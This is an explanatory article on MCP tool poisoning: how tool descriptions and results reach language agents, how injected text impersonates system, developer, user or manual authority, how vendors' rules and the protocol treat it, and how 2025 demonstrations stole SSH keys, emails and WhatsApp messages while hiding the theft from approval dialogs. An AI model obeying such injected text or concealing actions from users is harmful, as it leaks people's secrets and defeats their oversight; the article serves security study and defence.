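# MCP tool poisoning: how tool descriptions and tool results impersonate authority to language agents

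## How a tool's text reaches the model

Tool poisoning is an attack on language agents, which are applications that let a language model choose and use software tools on a person's behalf. The attacker puts instructions into the text that explains a tool to the model, which the model needs in order to use the tool. A model that follows these instructions may open private files, send data to a stranger or misuse a different tool, while the user believes it is doing an ordinary task. Attackers often claim authority they lack, for example by presenting the instructions as a system rule, a wish of the user or a technical requirement of the tool.

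Much of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications find and call external tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. An MCP tool works with any application that supports the protocol, whereas earlier schemes tied a tool to one vendor's products. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that joined the protocol's expansion, and cites a marketplace that listed more than 18,000 servers after about a year. In the release note for the protocol's July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. That figure includes automated and repeated downloads, so it indicates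 how widely the protocol has spread rather than how many users it has.

### One adder, from listing to answer

The user works in a host, the application that runs the language model, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The host connects to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools, and keeps a separate connecting component, called a client, for each server. According to the architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may run on the user's machine or on a remote one. Its author may be a company, a hobbyist or an unknown developer.

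The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), contains an example tool named `calculate_sum`, with the description "Add two numbers" and two numeric inputs, `a` and `b`. Suppose a user has connected a server offering this tool and asks the assistant for the sum of 17 and 25.

Before the question comes up, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. (Versions of the protocol before the July 2026 version required an opening handshake first.) The server answers with an entry for each tool, which contains the tool's name, a free-text description and an input schema. The schema specifies the arguments the tool accepts and can include a description of each one. The host merges the entries from all connected servers into one registry and places them in the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next words.

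When the question arrives, the model matches it against the descriptions and emits a call with the name `calculate_sum` and the values 17 and 25. The model only writes this call as text in an agreed format. The host intercepts the text and sends a `tools/call` request to the right server, which adds the numbers and returns the text "42". The host appends this result to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model writes its answer to the user. In a longer task, this loop repeats, and the host adds each new result to the same conversation.

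The protocol governs only the exchange between client and server. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, each host decides how to use its model and manage the context. Some hosts load every tool description at the start. Others use progressive discovery, fetching a tool's definition only when a task seems to need it. This choice matters for poisoning because a description can influence the model only once it is in the context.

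In this short exchange, the adder's author has written to the model in three places. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, match each place to a stage of the model's work. The model uses the tool description during planning to decide which tool suits the task, and the descriptions inside the input schema to fill in the arguments. It then interprets the result and chooses a next step. They note that the tool description is unstructured text with no limit on its length, no restriction on its content and no security information that a machine could check. The agent frameworks they studied (software kits for building agents) copy it into the context word for word.

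Tool text also reaches the model through smaller openings, such as error messages. When a call fails, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass the error message to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. An error message that tells the model what to do is therefore normal. The specification also advises that if a tool hands out temporary identifiers, its description should state when they expire, so that the model can take this into account. Honest tools often give the model directions, and a filter that removed every instruction would break many of them.

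### Roles in a single sequence

Applications label the parts of a model's input with roles, which mark where the text came from. OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, the message layout on which the company trained its gpt-oss models, lists five roles. The system message carries settings such as the current date. The developer message holds the instructions of whoever built the application, and the user message typically holds the person's input. Assistant messages contain the model's output, including its reasoning and tool calls. Tool messages contain what the tools returned. When instructions conflict, the system role takes priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. A ranking in which instructions from more trusted roles override those from less trusted ones is called an instruction hierarchy.

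Text from all of these roles still reaches the model as one sequence. Software first cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number, and the model receives the list of numbers. In the harmony format, reserved tokens mark where a message starts, where its header ends and its content begins, and where the message ends. The header names the role. The application always sets this role from outside, according to an early specification of model behaviour (OpenAI, 2024).

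To add 17 and 25, a gpt-oss model would thus process one continuous sequence of tokens: the system message, the developer's instructions, the adder's definition, the user's question, the model's brief reasoning, the call and the result. OpenAI advises developers to feed the reasoning back during a series of tool calls, because the model needs it to continue, and to drop it once the model has given a final answer.

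A conventional program can keep its commands and data apart, but a language model receives both in the same sequence of tokens. Only a few more tokens in that sequence separate a developer's instructions from third-party text. Whether the model gives each piece of text the weight its label calls for depends on its training. Text labeled as a tool result can still resemble a developer's instruction.

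A message's label also doesn't reliably show who wrote the text inside it. In OpenAI's harmony format, tool definitions belong in the developer message, where the descriptions appear as comments above the functions and arguments they explain. For the Claude models, according to *define tools* in Anthropic's developer documentation, the API builds a special system prompt that contains the tool definitions, followed by the developer's own system prompt. A sentence by the adder's author can therefore appear in the developer message or the system prompt merely because it describes a tool. Harmony gives tool results their own role, which ranks lowest, while Anthropic has developers return them in a new user message, inside a block that identifies them as a tool's result.

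| What the server's author writes | In a harmless adder | When the model uses it | Position in OpenAI's harmony format | Position in Anthropic's interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | "Add two numbers" | Planning | Comment in the developer message | System prompt, ahead of the developer's own text |
| Argument description in the input schema | For instance, "first number to add" | Filling in arguments | Comment in the developer message | System prompt, ahead of the developer's own text |
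| Tool result | "42" | Reading results | Tool message under the tool's name | Result block in a user message |

The same author's text therefore ranks high before the call, as a tool description, and much lower after it, as a tool result. A description's presence in the developer message is poor evidence that the developer wrote it, and position alone does not determine how much a model should trust the text.

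### The same adder, poisoned

Now suppose that the adder's author is dishonest. The code still adds correctly, but the author changes the tool's metadata, which comprises its name, description and input schema. After "Add two numbers", the description now says that before any addition the assistant must read a particular private file on the user's machine and pass its contents in a third argument, supposedly because the calculation depends on it. It also discourages the assistant from bothering the user with such details. The schema gains a matching argument with an innocuous name, such as `sidenote`, which carried the stolen credentials in the demonstration by Huang and colleagues.

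The user again asks for 17 plus 25. A model that accepts the extra step first calls a file-reading tool, which the host or some honest server provides, and then calls the adder with 17, 25 and the file's contents. The host sends all three arguments to the attacker's server, which returns 42. This theft requires no programming error in the host, the file tool or the protocol. Huang and colleagues write that the exploitation happens on the client's side, in the model's reasoning, even though execution takes place on the server's side.

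The model has the complete description in its context from the start, but the user sees very little of it. MCP provides a separate title field for display, so a host can show a friendly name and hide the description. Huang and colleagues found that Cline, a coding assistant, and Claude's command-line client do display descriptions on a configuration page at setup, but that important information becomes hard to see once the agent is running. Claude Desktop and Cline ask for approval before a call and show every argument, but long values run past the edge of the dialog, so the user has to scroll sideways to read them. People who approve calls all day tend not to scroll. The final answer is also correct, so it gives the user no reason to check.

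Some versions of the attack work even if the user never asks for a sum. The adder's description enters the context, along with those of all the other tools, when the host loads the tool list. It can include a rule about a mail tool on a different server, for instance that every outgoing message must be copied to a certain address. If the model follows the rule, it sends the copies through the legitimate mail tool. Researchers call this influence on another server's tool shadowing. Shaikh and Montaruli cite work by Li and colleagues on generating such attacks automatically, under the name implicit tool poisoning. An approval dialog for the adder offers no protection because the model never calls the adder. The dialog for the mail tool could still reveal the extra address, if the user reads it. Progressive discovery helps as long as the host has not loaded the adder's definition, because the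 poisoned text is then not in the context.

The poisoned adder is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model reads while working rather than in the user's message. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection through a tool's metadata. Invariant Labs, a security company, gave the first public demonstration in April 2025. If the instructions are in a tool's result instead, the attack is called tool-result injection. For example, the adder could have an innocent description but return "42" along with an instruction to fetch the file.

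### Who the attacker is

Studies of these attacks assume one of two quite different adversaries, and their results are easy to misread without knowing which.

One kind of attacker controls a server. In Shaikh and Montaruli's threat model, this attacker can write the tool descriptions, argument descriptions and results, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's messages, the framework's code or the model's weights. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer, only to publish the server as a package or registry entry and wait for somebody to install it or for it to spread through a shared configuration file. Huang and colleagues also include attackers who take over a previously legitimate server. The poisoned description can be in place before the user types anything, and the attacker can replace it later because the protocol allows tool lists to change. Whatever the model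 puts into the arguments of a call also goes straight to the attacker, as the contents of the file did in the example above.

The other adversary can only place content that an honest tool returns. This is possible with tools that fetch web pages, read mail or retrieve reports from a public issue tracker, because strangers write much of what those tools return, but not with an honest adder, whose result depends only on two numbers. The attacker cannot change any tool description and has to wait until the agent happens to retrieve the planted text. The honest server also won't send stolen data to the attacker, so the injected instructions usually have to make the agent use another tool that can send data out or do the damage directly.

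Carefully vetting servers before installation can keep out the first adversary's poisoned descriptions, but it doesn't protect against a hostile web page delivered by a thoroughly vetted browsing tool that is working as its author intended.

### Whose authority the text borrows

An injected instruction can be a bare command, but those covered here more often impersonate authority. Authority impersonation is text from a less trusted source that is presented as coming from, or required by, a more trusted one.

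Text that impersonates the system imitates platform notices. In the adder's description, it might be a heading in capitals followed by a security check that supposedly precedes all arithmetic. Text that impersonates the developer invokes the application, for example by citing company policy on how the assistant must handle files. Text that impersonates the user expresses a wish or consent that the user never gave. A tool result could mention in passing that the user has already agreed to share the file, or imitate the layout of a new user message. None of these imitations requires the attacker to change the real role label, because any effect they have comes from their wording and formatting.

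Impersonating the tool's own manual is less conspicuous. In the description of the poisoned adder above, nothing is attributed to Anthropic or the user, and the only claim is that the tool will not work without the file. The description really is the adder's manual, but the requirement is false. The claim is hard to dismiss on sight because real tools do have requirements. In one example in the MCP specification, a shopping tool needs the identifier of a basket that the model must first create with another tool.

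An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. The injected text uses the first person and the clipped style of a model working through a problem, as though the model had already concluded that sending the file was sensible. The harmony format shows why this is at least conceivable. During a series of tool calls, the model's earlier reasoning and the tool results appear close together in the same sequence, and only the labels distinguish them.

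Published classifications group these attacks differently. Shaikh and Montaruli treat "authority spoofing" as one of 25 attack classes and assign it to a spoofing entry in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. One of their test scenarios began as an attempt to exploit protocol version negotiation. They moved it to authority spoofing after finding that models were responding to the marker of authority in the text and that the negotiation had little effect. They would probably classify a false requirement in a tool's manual as direct poisoning of a description. A study may therefore report few cases of "authority spoofing" even if its test material contains many claims of authority.

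### What counts as a successful attack

Most experiments in this field report an attack success rate, which is the share of valid test runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on how each study defines success. For the poisoned adder, one researcher might count a success as soon as the model emits a call with the file's contents in the third argument. Another might wait until the host has executed the call, and a third until the data has reached a server the attacker controls.

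These readings can diverge widely, as they do in Shaikh and Montaruli's results. They combined 12 frameworks (counting direct use of OpenAI's interface as one), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios into 9,720 test cells and reported a success rate of 22.9%, or 2,113 vulnerable cells. The evidence of success was a dispatched call to the attacker's tool in 64.9% of those cells and confirmed network contact with the attacker's endpoint in 23.0%. The researchers verified that a secret had arrived in only the remaining 12.1%, or roughly 256 cells, which is less than 3% of all tests. That measure is too strict for scenarios with a different aim, such as an unauthorised file read, but a reader who takes 22.9% for the share of tests in which secrets leaked would be off by a factor of about eight. The reported rate also implies a denominator of some 9,200 cells, around 500 fewer than the full matrix.

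## What the written rules say about trusting tool text

Two kinds of document address how much weight tool text should get. Companies that train language models publish guidelines for how the models should behave, and the Model Context Protocol has a specification for the hosts, clients and servers around the model. The guidelines are fairly clear about tool results, such as the adder's "42". Neither the guidelines nor the specification is as clear about tool descriptions, even though the model reads them earlier and has to rely on them.

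### Tool results count as information

OpenAI's public guidelines, the Model Spec, centre on a chain of command, a form of instruction hierarchy. In an explanation from March 2026, OpenAI lists itself, developers and users as sources of instructions, but not tool authors. The *Model Spec* (2025) also uses the chain of command to settle conflicts between broader goals, such as empowering users and preventing serious harm.

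Tool messages had no authority in the 2025 rules. OpenAI had already told its models in 2024 to presume that tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text in any message contain untrusted data. Any instruction in such material counts as information. If the adder's result also asks for a private file, the model may tell the user about the request but has no reason to fetch the file. A user can still ask the agent to carry out the steps in a document, in which case the agent acts on the user's authority and takes only the details from the document.

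The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found it philosophically and practically similar to the old edition, though he was judging the whole document and not the clause on tool output. The emphasis on intent gives a model another reason to refuse the poisoned adder, since a person who asks for a sum is very unlikely to want a private file sent to a stranger. It also gives attackers a reason to phrase their instructions as the user's wishes. The rules are a target for training, and a particular model may fall short of them. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI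 says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of principles published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators (the companies and developers who build on the model) and users. Tool results, documents and search results are inputs to the conversation, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but decide what to do based on what the operator and user want. Claude may judge how reliable an input is, and can trust a well-established programming tool more than a dubious website. But reliability doesn't give a tool authority, so a model can reasonably trust a calculator's answer without following instructions in its output.

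### The protocol's binding rule covers annotations

The MCP specification is written for programmers, not models. Words such as MUST and SHOULD have fixed technical meanings in it only when they appear in all capitals. Its current tools page has one rule with such a word about whether to trust what a server reports about its tools: "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The June 2025 and November 2025 versions of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) contain the same sentence.

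A server can describe a tool's behaviour with annotations, which are optional labels separate from the tool's description. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may destroy something. In a post about annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that a host might approve a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically and ask the user to confirm a destructive one. A dishonest server could therefore avoid that confirmation by labelling a harmful tool read-only. To prevent this, the protocol's schema documentation describes all annotations as hints and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. When the project first reviewed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what purpose annotations serve if the client knows it cannot trust them. They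 are still useful when the host already trusts the server for some other reason.

The maintainers' post also discusses a suggestion for richer labels, which would record whether a tool reads private data, handles untrusted content or can send data out. A client could then block a session from combining all three. Several open proposals for the protocol try to define such labels. The new labels would have the same weakness as the existing ones, because a malicious server would fill them in itself.

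The rule for a tool's free-text description is weaker. The June 2025 version defined this field as a "Human-readable description of functionality", and the binding sentence about annotations does not mention it. The closest provision is a security principle on the Model Context Protocol overview page, under which "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" should be considered untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The free-text description surely describes the tool's behaviour, and "such as" makes annotations only one example, so the principle plausibly covers it. But the "should" is in lower case, so by the document's own convention the principle lacks the force of a formal requirement.

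The principles on consent also use a lower-case "must" and "should". Hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what each tool does before authorising it. The overview page returns to capitals only to recommend that implementors build robust consent flows, document the security implications and follow good practice. It acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce any of this. It doesn't explain how a server becomes trusted or what a client should do with a description it has classified as untrusted, so a client that copies the text word for word into the model's context could still claim to comply.

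The specification recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model. This works well for structured data, where a client can check that a field contains a number, but it helps little with prose because a hostile instruction is also valid text.

The protocol project has taken more care with other material from servers. The July 2026 version includes an official extension, MCP Apps, that lets a server supply interactive pages for the host to display in an isolated frame. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, tools declare the page templates in advance so that hosts can review them for security before anything runs. Hosts also receive tool descriptions in advance, so they could review those too, but each host decides whether to do so.

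### Where descriptions fall between the categories

The adder's result has low authority whether authority depends on who wrote the text or on where it appears. Its description is harder to rank because it appears among the developer's instructions. The description has the same authority as those instructions if position decides, but deserves no more obedience than the result if authorship does.

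OpenAI's rule about quoted text could resolve this, because it covers material in structured formats such as JSON in any message, including a developer's. The server sends a tool description to the host as a JSON field, but the harmony format turns it into a comment without quotation marks. Whether the rule applies may therefore depend on a formatting step that neither the user nor the server's author controls. Anthropic's constitution is similarly ambiguous. Its category of inputs covers other content that an operator or user provides, which could include tool descriptions, but the descriptions arrive in the system prompt, where operators normally give Claude their instructions.

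Treating descriptions only as data would not solve the problem either, because honest descriptions often contain instructions for the model. Shaikh and Montaruli collected 125 harmless descriptions, nearly all from public servers, and at least six of them refer the model to a sibling tool, with advice such as "Use read_text_file instead". A model that ignored such advice would choose worse tools.

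The July 2026 version of the protocol makes servers more dependent on this kind of cooperation. It removed sessions, which let a server remember what a client had done before. According to the Model Context Protocol release note, a server that needs to carry information from one call to the next should now issue a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back as an argument. The server's text has to get the model to keep the handle and return it at the right moment. An attacker can use poisoned text to request a file's contents in much the same way, by presenting them as another value that the next call needs.

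Another extension, Skills over MCP, openly delivers what the overview page describes as rich, structured instructions for agent workflows. Client and server must both opt in, so a host that supports it has at least decided to accept instructions from servers. Hosts make no comparable decision about tool descriptions, because they cannot offer a tool to a model without some account of what the tool does.

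A careful reader can infer from these texts that an unknown server's description deserves suspicion, but the texts don't specify how far a model may follow a description that it has reason to suspect and still needs.

### Three ways to trust a description

A host or model can treat a tool description as documentation, as an instruction from the developer, or as data from a third party. Each has some support in the rules or in vendor practice, and each fails in different cases.

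The protocol's 2025 definition suggests that a tool description is documentation. The model would learn from it what the tool does and how to call it, including formats, units and preconditions, as a programmer would from a manual. A rule about another server's mail tool does not belong in an adder's documentation, so the model can disregard it, and shadowing fails. A host could still allow references to tools on the same server, which would preserve the harmless advice about sibling tools. False requirements are harder to stop, because the poisoned adder's claim that it needs the contents of a file looks like ordinary documentation, which people generally believe.

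A tool description's position in the context supports the second treatment, as a developer instruction. This is right when the developer wrote the description. For example, a company may build both a customer service agent and its refund tool, and write in the tool's description that the agent must look up the order before issuing a refund. But if the server belongs to a stranger, the same treatment gives the stranger the developer's authority. OpenAI's ordering ranks developers above users, so the stranger's description could in principle override the user's objection. It could also govern the tools of every other server, and if two servers issued contradictory rules, the ranking would not settle which one to follow.

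Treating the description as third-party data puts it on the same level as a tool result. Applied strictly, this would be unworkable, because the model could not act on any precondition the description states. A more usable version treats the description as a claim about how to do what the user has already asked for. Creating a basket serves a user's request to buy shoes if the shopping tool needs one, but reading a private file doesn't help add two numbers, even if the addition tool's description calls for it. The difficult cases are when a harmful step resembles a necessary one. For example, a tool that publishes a website might need a configuration file that contains passwords. The model then has to judge whether the tool really needs the file, relying mainly on a description that may itself be malicious.

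| Sentence in a description | As documentation | As developer instruction | As third-party data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool needs the identifier of an existing basket | Follow | Follow | Follow if the user's request calls for it |
| Use another tool on this server for text files | Follow, if the manual may cover sibling tools | Follow | Take as advice |
| The adder needs the contents of a private file | Likely to follow, because it looks like a precondition | Follow, unless a higher rule forbids it | Refuse, because a sum needs no file |
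| Copy every outgoing email to a certain address | Disregard, because it concerns another server's tool | Follow | Disregard, because the user did not ask for it |

The protocol's phrase "unless obtained from a trusted server" in effect makes the choice between these treatments depend on where the description came from. Vendors and their critics disagree about who should decide which servers are trusted.

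### Five reports, five rejections

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, reported their findings to vendors before presenting their study at a security workshop in November 2026. They filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all five, some for better reasons than others.

The maintainers of the MCP software development kit, the code programmers use to build clients and servers, rejected a report about rug pulls, in which a server changes a tool after the user has approved it. They replied that the protection lies in "host-side review of tool calls" and not in a notification that the attacker controls. They are right about the notification, because the protocol relies on the server to announce changes to its tool list, and a malicious server can just not send the announcement. But a client can detect a change without the server's cooperation if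 it stores a fingerprint of each description when it first receives it and compares later versions, as Shaikh and Montaruli recommend. Reviewing calls is also a poor substitute for reviewing descriptions, because a call to the mail tool can look normal to a user who doesn't know that another tool's description has changed.

LangChain, the most downloaded agent framework in the study, received two reports. It replied to the first, on data authenticity, that its library is supposed to pass on information exactly as the MCP server specifies it and is the wrong place for validation. There are good engineering reasons for this. An adapter that quietly rewrote or dropped descriptions would cause faults that are hard to trace, and the developers of the application built on top know more about which servers to trust. Yet a library could pass the text on unchanged and still offer an optional check.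 None of the frameworks in the study had a configurable allowlist of descriptions or compared successive versions of them.

The second report to LangChain concerned a function that skipped checking tool arguments against the input schema. LangChain closed it, saying the function worked as intended. This is a different problem from poisoned descriptions, since arguments can match their schema and still contain a stolen file. So not all five rejections were refusals to deal with tool poisoning itself.

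Microsoft's security response centre rejected a report about AutoGen, its framework for systems of several agents, because an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The report concerned Microsoft's own code, but Shaikh and Montaruli ran their attack tests on AG2, a separate version maintained by a community, so Microsoft was not responding to results about its own product. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, similarly classed the behaviour as a matter of trusted configuration and said it expects users to vet an MCP server as they would any other third-party interface. It agreed to make the implications clearer in its documentation, which is the only concession recorded in the study.

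Microsoft and deepset both base their case on the claim that whoever installs a server has decided to trust it. This argument is strong for a server that runs on the user's own machine, because a malicious local program can read the private file directly and send it off without having to persuade a model, unless the host confines it. The specification's overview page warns that tools represent arbitrary code execution. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their malicious server locally, where this objection is strongest, but they note that the same poisoned fields travel over remote connections.

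A remote server, by contrast, has no access to the user's files, but a poisoned description gives it a way to reach them through the model. Even a local server may lack access to an online mail account that the agent can use. The argument from choice also assumes that users know what they have chosen, but hosts often hide the description and the server can change it later. A user who trusts a stranger's tool to add numbers has not agreed to let it direct the mail tool. deepset's comparison with other third-party interfaces has a similar weakness, because the data those interfaces return does not normally change a conventional program's task.

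Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that there is a "structural accountability vacuum", in which each layer leaves the problem to the next. The replies support a more modest version of this claim. Vendors of frameworks and development kits decline to inspect descriptions and expect the host, the application or the user to do it. Three of the 12 configurations studied had a security policy file, and none of these files addressed tool descriptions. Haystack's policy explicitly leaves it to the application to handle attacks through unsanitised external input. But the five reports went to makers of frameworks and development kits, and none concerned a desktop host or a model. Model makers have accepted part of the task in writing, at least for instructions in tool results, though Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection.

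Their account of the protocol also needs correcting. They write that the MCP specification leaves security "implementation-defined" and has no mandatory requirements for handling tool descriptions. Their reference list cites the November 2024 version as current, with a last visit in July 2026. By then the project had published at least two later versions, and five days after that visit it released the one that the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, names as the latest. The overview page, as it stood in June 2026, does not contain the phrase "implementation-defined" and has a full set of security principles. The specification has also imposed a binding rule on how clients treat annotations since at least June 2025. The two researchers are nearly right about tool descriptions, because that rule concerns annotations and the principle that plausibly extends to descriptions is advice.

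One proposal is for the protocol to require a label that separates descriptions for human readers from instructions to the model, so that a client could apply a different trust policy to each. Because the server would supply the label, a client could not assume it was accurate. The label would help only if the host enforced it, for instance by refusing every action based on text labelled as description.

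### Guidance from outside the protocol

Security bodies have begun to recognise tool poisoning as a risk. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, ranks tool poisoning third on its MCP list, as MCP03:2025. Shaikh and Montaruli link their class of input-schema attacks to this entry, so a reviewer who checks only a tool's main description would miss part of what the entry covers. The entry gives auditors and buyers a common name for the problem but does not oblige vendors to fix it.

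The US National Security Agency (NSA) hosts a 2026 paper on its website about security design considerations for MCP. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute it to the NSA alone in their main text, but to the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly in their reference list. They describe it as a warning about deployment, so it belongs with the advice to organisations that run these systems.

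Google's Chrome team has given more detailed advice for a related technology, WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to an AI agent in the visitor's browser. As Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports, Chrome published one guide for agent developers and another for tool developers. The first names tool descriptions and tool results as the two main routes of attack. It calls tool poisoning a "malicious manifest" and tool-result injection a "contaminated output", which even a trusted tool can return if the output includes third-party content. The guide also notes that the threat exists without WebMCP.

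Chrome's position on responsibility differs from that of the framework vendors. In its guide, Chrome says that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, because language models are probabilistic, and asks agent developers to build controls around it. Some of these controls follow fixed rules that limit the length of tool responses, restrict which websites an agent may deal with, or require the user's confirmation before an action. Others are less certain, such as classifiers that scan descriptions and outputs, or a second model that checks each planned call. Chrome also says agents should assume that a tool can change something unless it is explicitly marked read-only.

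Tool developers should also mark tools that return outside content with `untrustedContentHint`, so that the agent examines the output more closely. They should share tools only with websites they trust, even if the tools are read-only, since those can still reveal information about the user. These hints work when an honest developer's tool returns text from strangers, but a hostile site can leave out the warning or label a harmful tool read-only. The MCP project distrusts annotations from unknown servers for the same reason.

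The argument that the user chose to trust the server is also much weaker on the web. Someone has to add an MCP server to a host's configuration, but an agent may encounter a website's tools just by opening a page, perhaps while logged in to the user's accounts.

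## The first demonstrations and the forms of attack they established

Between 1 April and 30 May 2025, security researchers published the demonstrations that gave tool poisoning its name and established most of its variants. These are case reports, each describing one or a few set-ups in which an agent did what an attacker wanted. Most include the attacker's text, the agent's steps and some account of what the user could see, but they usually omit the number of attempts and the software version.

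### The original adder

The poisoned adder first appeared in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Invariant Labs tested it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The attacker controlled one server and used a block of text tagged as important to falsely require the model to pass the contents of two files in the adder's third argument. The files were Cursor's list of MCP servers, which typically contains credentials for them, and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote computers.

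The block also instructed the model to explain at length how addition works, down to the axioms, as cover while it read the files, and not to mention the files because they might upset the user. The text was written with the authority of a technical manual and a pretended concern for the user's feelings.

Cursor's agent read both files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a short summary and left out the key even when expanded, so the user could not see what the call contained.

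In the published code, the adder returns the sum and ignores the third argument, so the secrets reach the attacker's program but go no further. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, wrote a simplified version that posts the argument to an outside address before returning the sum.

### Shadowing a trusted mail tool

For its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and the attacker's server offered another adder. The adder's description named the mail tool and described a supposed side effect on it. According to the description, every email had to go to a certain address "to prevent proxying issues", with the real recipient written in the body for the system to extract later. Otherwise, the application would crash and all data would be lost.

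This description goes beyond giving false instructions for its own tool, because it sets a rule for someone else's. It also switches to "we" when explaining why the user should not be told about the rule, as though the operator of the whole system had written it. Cursor's agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had explicitly named another recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the adder. In the log, the wrong address appeared only in the arguments of the mail call.

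The attacker has to know which tool to shadow. The description used the mail tool's exact name, which is probably easy to find for a popular public server and harder for a company's private one.

### The rug pull and the WhatsApp case

The April notification only described the rug pull, a change to a tool after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compared this to an attacker uploading a useful package to a public software repository and adding harmful code in a later version.

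Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) put the rug pull into practice. The user's agent had access to `whatsapp-mcp`, a legitimate server that reads and sends messages through a personal WhatsApp account. The attacker's server offered a tool for fetching a random fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the server first launched, and the user approved it. On the second launch, the server sent a new description, and the client did not ask for approval again.

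In the new description, the attacker told the agent to send every WhatsApp message to a particular phone number, supposedly a proxy that would forward it. The agent was also to attach the user's recent messages so that the proxy could "validate" the user's identity, which made the theft look like a security check. As in the mail experiment, the attacker warned of a system crash and called the arrangement an implementation detail that did not concern the user.

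When the user sent a message, Cursor's agent followed these rules. The confirmation dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. A long run of spaces pushed the stolen messages out of view to the right, and Cursor hid the scroll bar. The attacker's description specified those spaces, so the attacker had designed it to exploit the weaknesses of this dialog.

Invariant Labs wrote that the attack could take the user's entire chat history when that history was in context. The tool description's instructions covered only the result of an earlier call that lists chats, so the agent could leak what it had already loaded, which may be much less than everything in the account.

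The theft would have worked even if the attacker's server had run in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to files or the network, because its tool description would still have reached the model. The legitimate server read the messages, and WhatsApp itself carried them to the attacker. This bears on the objection that a malicious local server could steal files without any help from a model, since here the malicious server needed no access to files.

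On 9 April, Invariant Labs extended the post with a tool-result injection attack, which needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to know the target's WhatsApp number and send a message, which the agent would read when it listed the chats. The first version of the text failed when delivered this way. The researchers then began the message with the characters that end a message record in the tool's output, so that the rest appeared to be outside the message. They compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types characters that close a data field so that the database runs the rest of the entry as a command.

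The revised message also contained a note, directed at the model's reasoning, asking it to keep the instructions as an important memory. The message worked in Cursor, and the agent sent out phone numbers of people the user had recently been in contact with. Invariant Labs found attacking through a tool result slightly harder than through a poisoned description. It guessed that models may give tool results less authority because of training on an instruction hierarchy, or that results are less prominent in the context. Two prompts in one client are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

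### Instructions that act before any call

*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gave the general name "line jumping" to an effect that shadowing had already demonstrated. A tool description influences the model as soon as the client connects to the server, before any tool call and therefore before any approval dialog. *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how Claude Desktop loads tool definitions this way each time it starts.

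Trail of Bits wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reports on the user's workstation. According to the description, the computer runs an obscure operating system, nearly identical to Linux, on which every command needs a special prefix. The description gives an invented meaning for each part of the prefix. The prefix actually gives every account on the machine read and write access to the user's home directory.

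The instruction draws authority from two sources, technical documentation for an operating system that does not exist and the description's claim that internal auditing and data protection rules require the tool. The description also lists sample questions, including some for which the model should apply the prefix without calling the tool. Trail of Bits reported that the clients and models it tested followed the instruction when using other tools. It named Claude Desktop as one of them but did not list them all or say how many it tested.

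Unlike the stolen WhatsApp messages, the harmful part of this command is in plain view if the user has to approve it. Trail of Bits argued that people would approve it anyway, because they tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well. A developer who is new to Linux can't easily tell a harmful prefix from a necessary one. Cursor, Cline and Windsurf (another coding editor) also let users turn on automatic execution, which runs commands without anyone checking them first.

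Two days later, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described an attack that waits for a trigger. The attacker's tool poses as a spellchecker and compliance checker. When the words "thank you" appear in the conversation, the model is supposed to call the tool and pass it the entire conversation, including the results of other tools. Until then, the server does nothing unusual. A more selective attacker could have the model wait for text formatted like a bank account number or a cloud access key.

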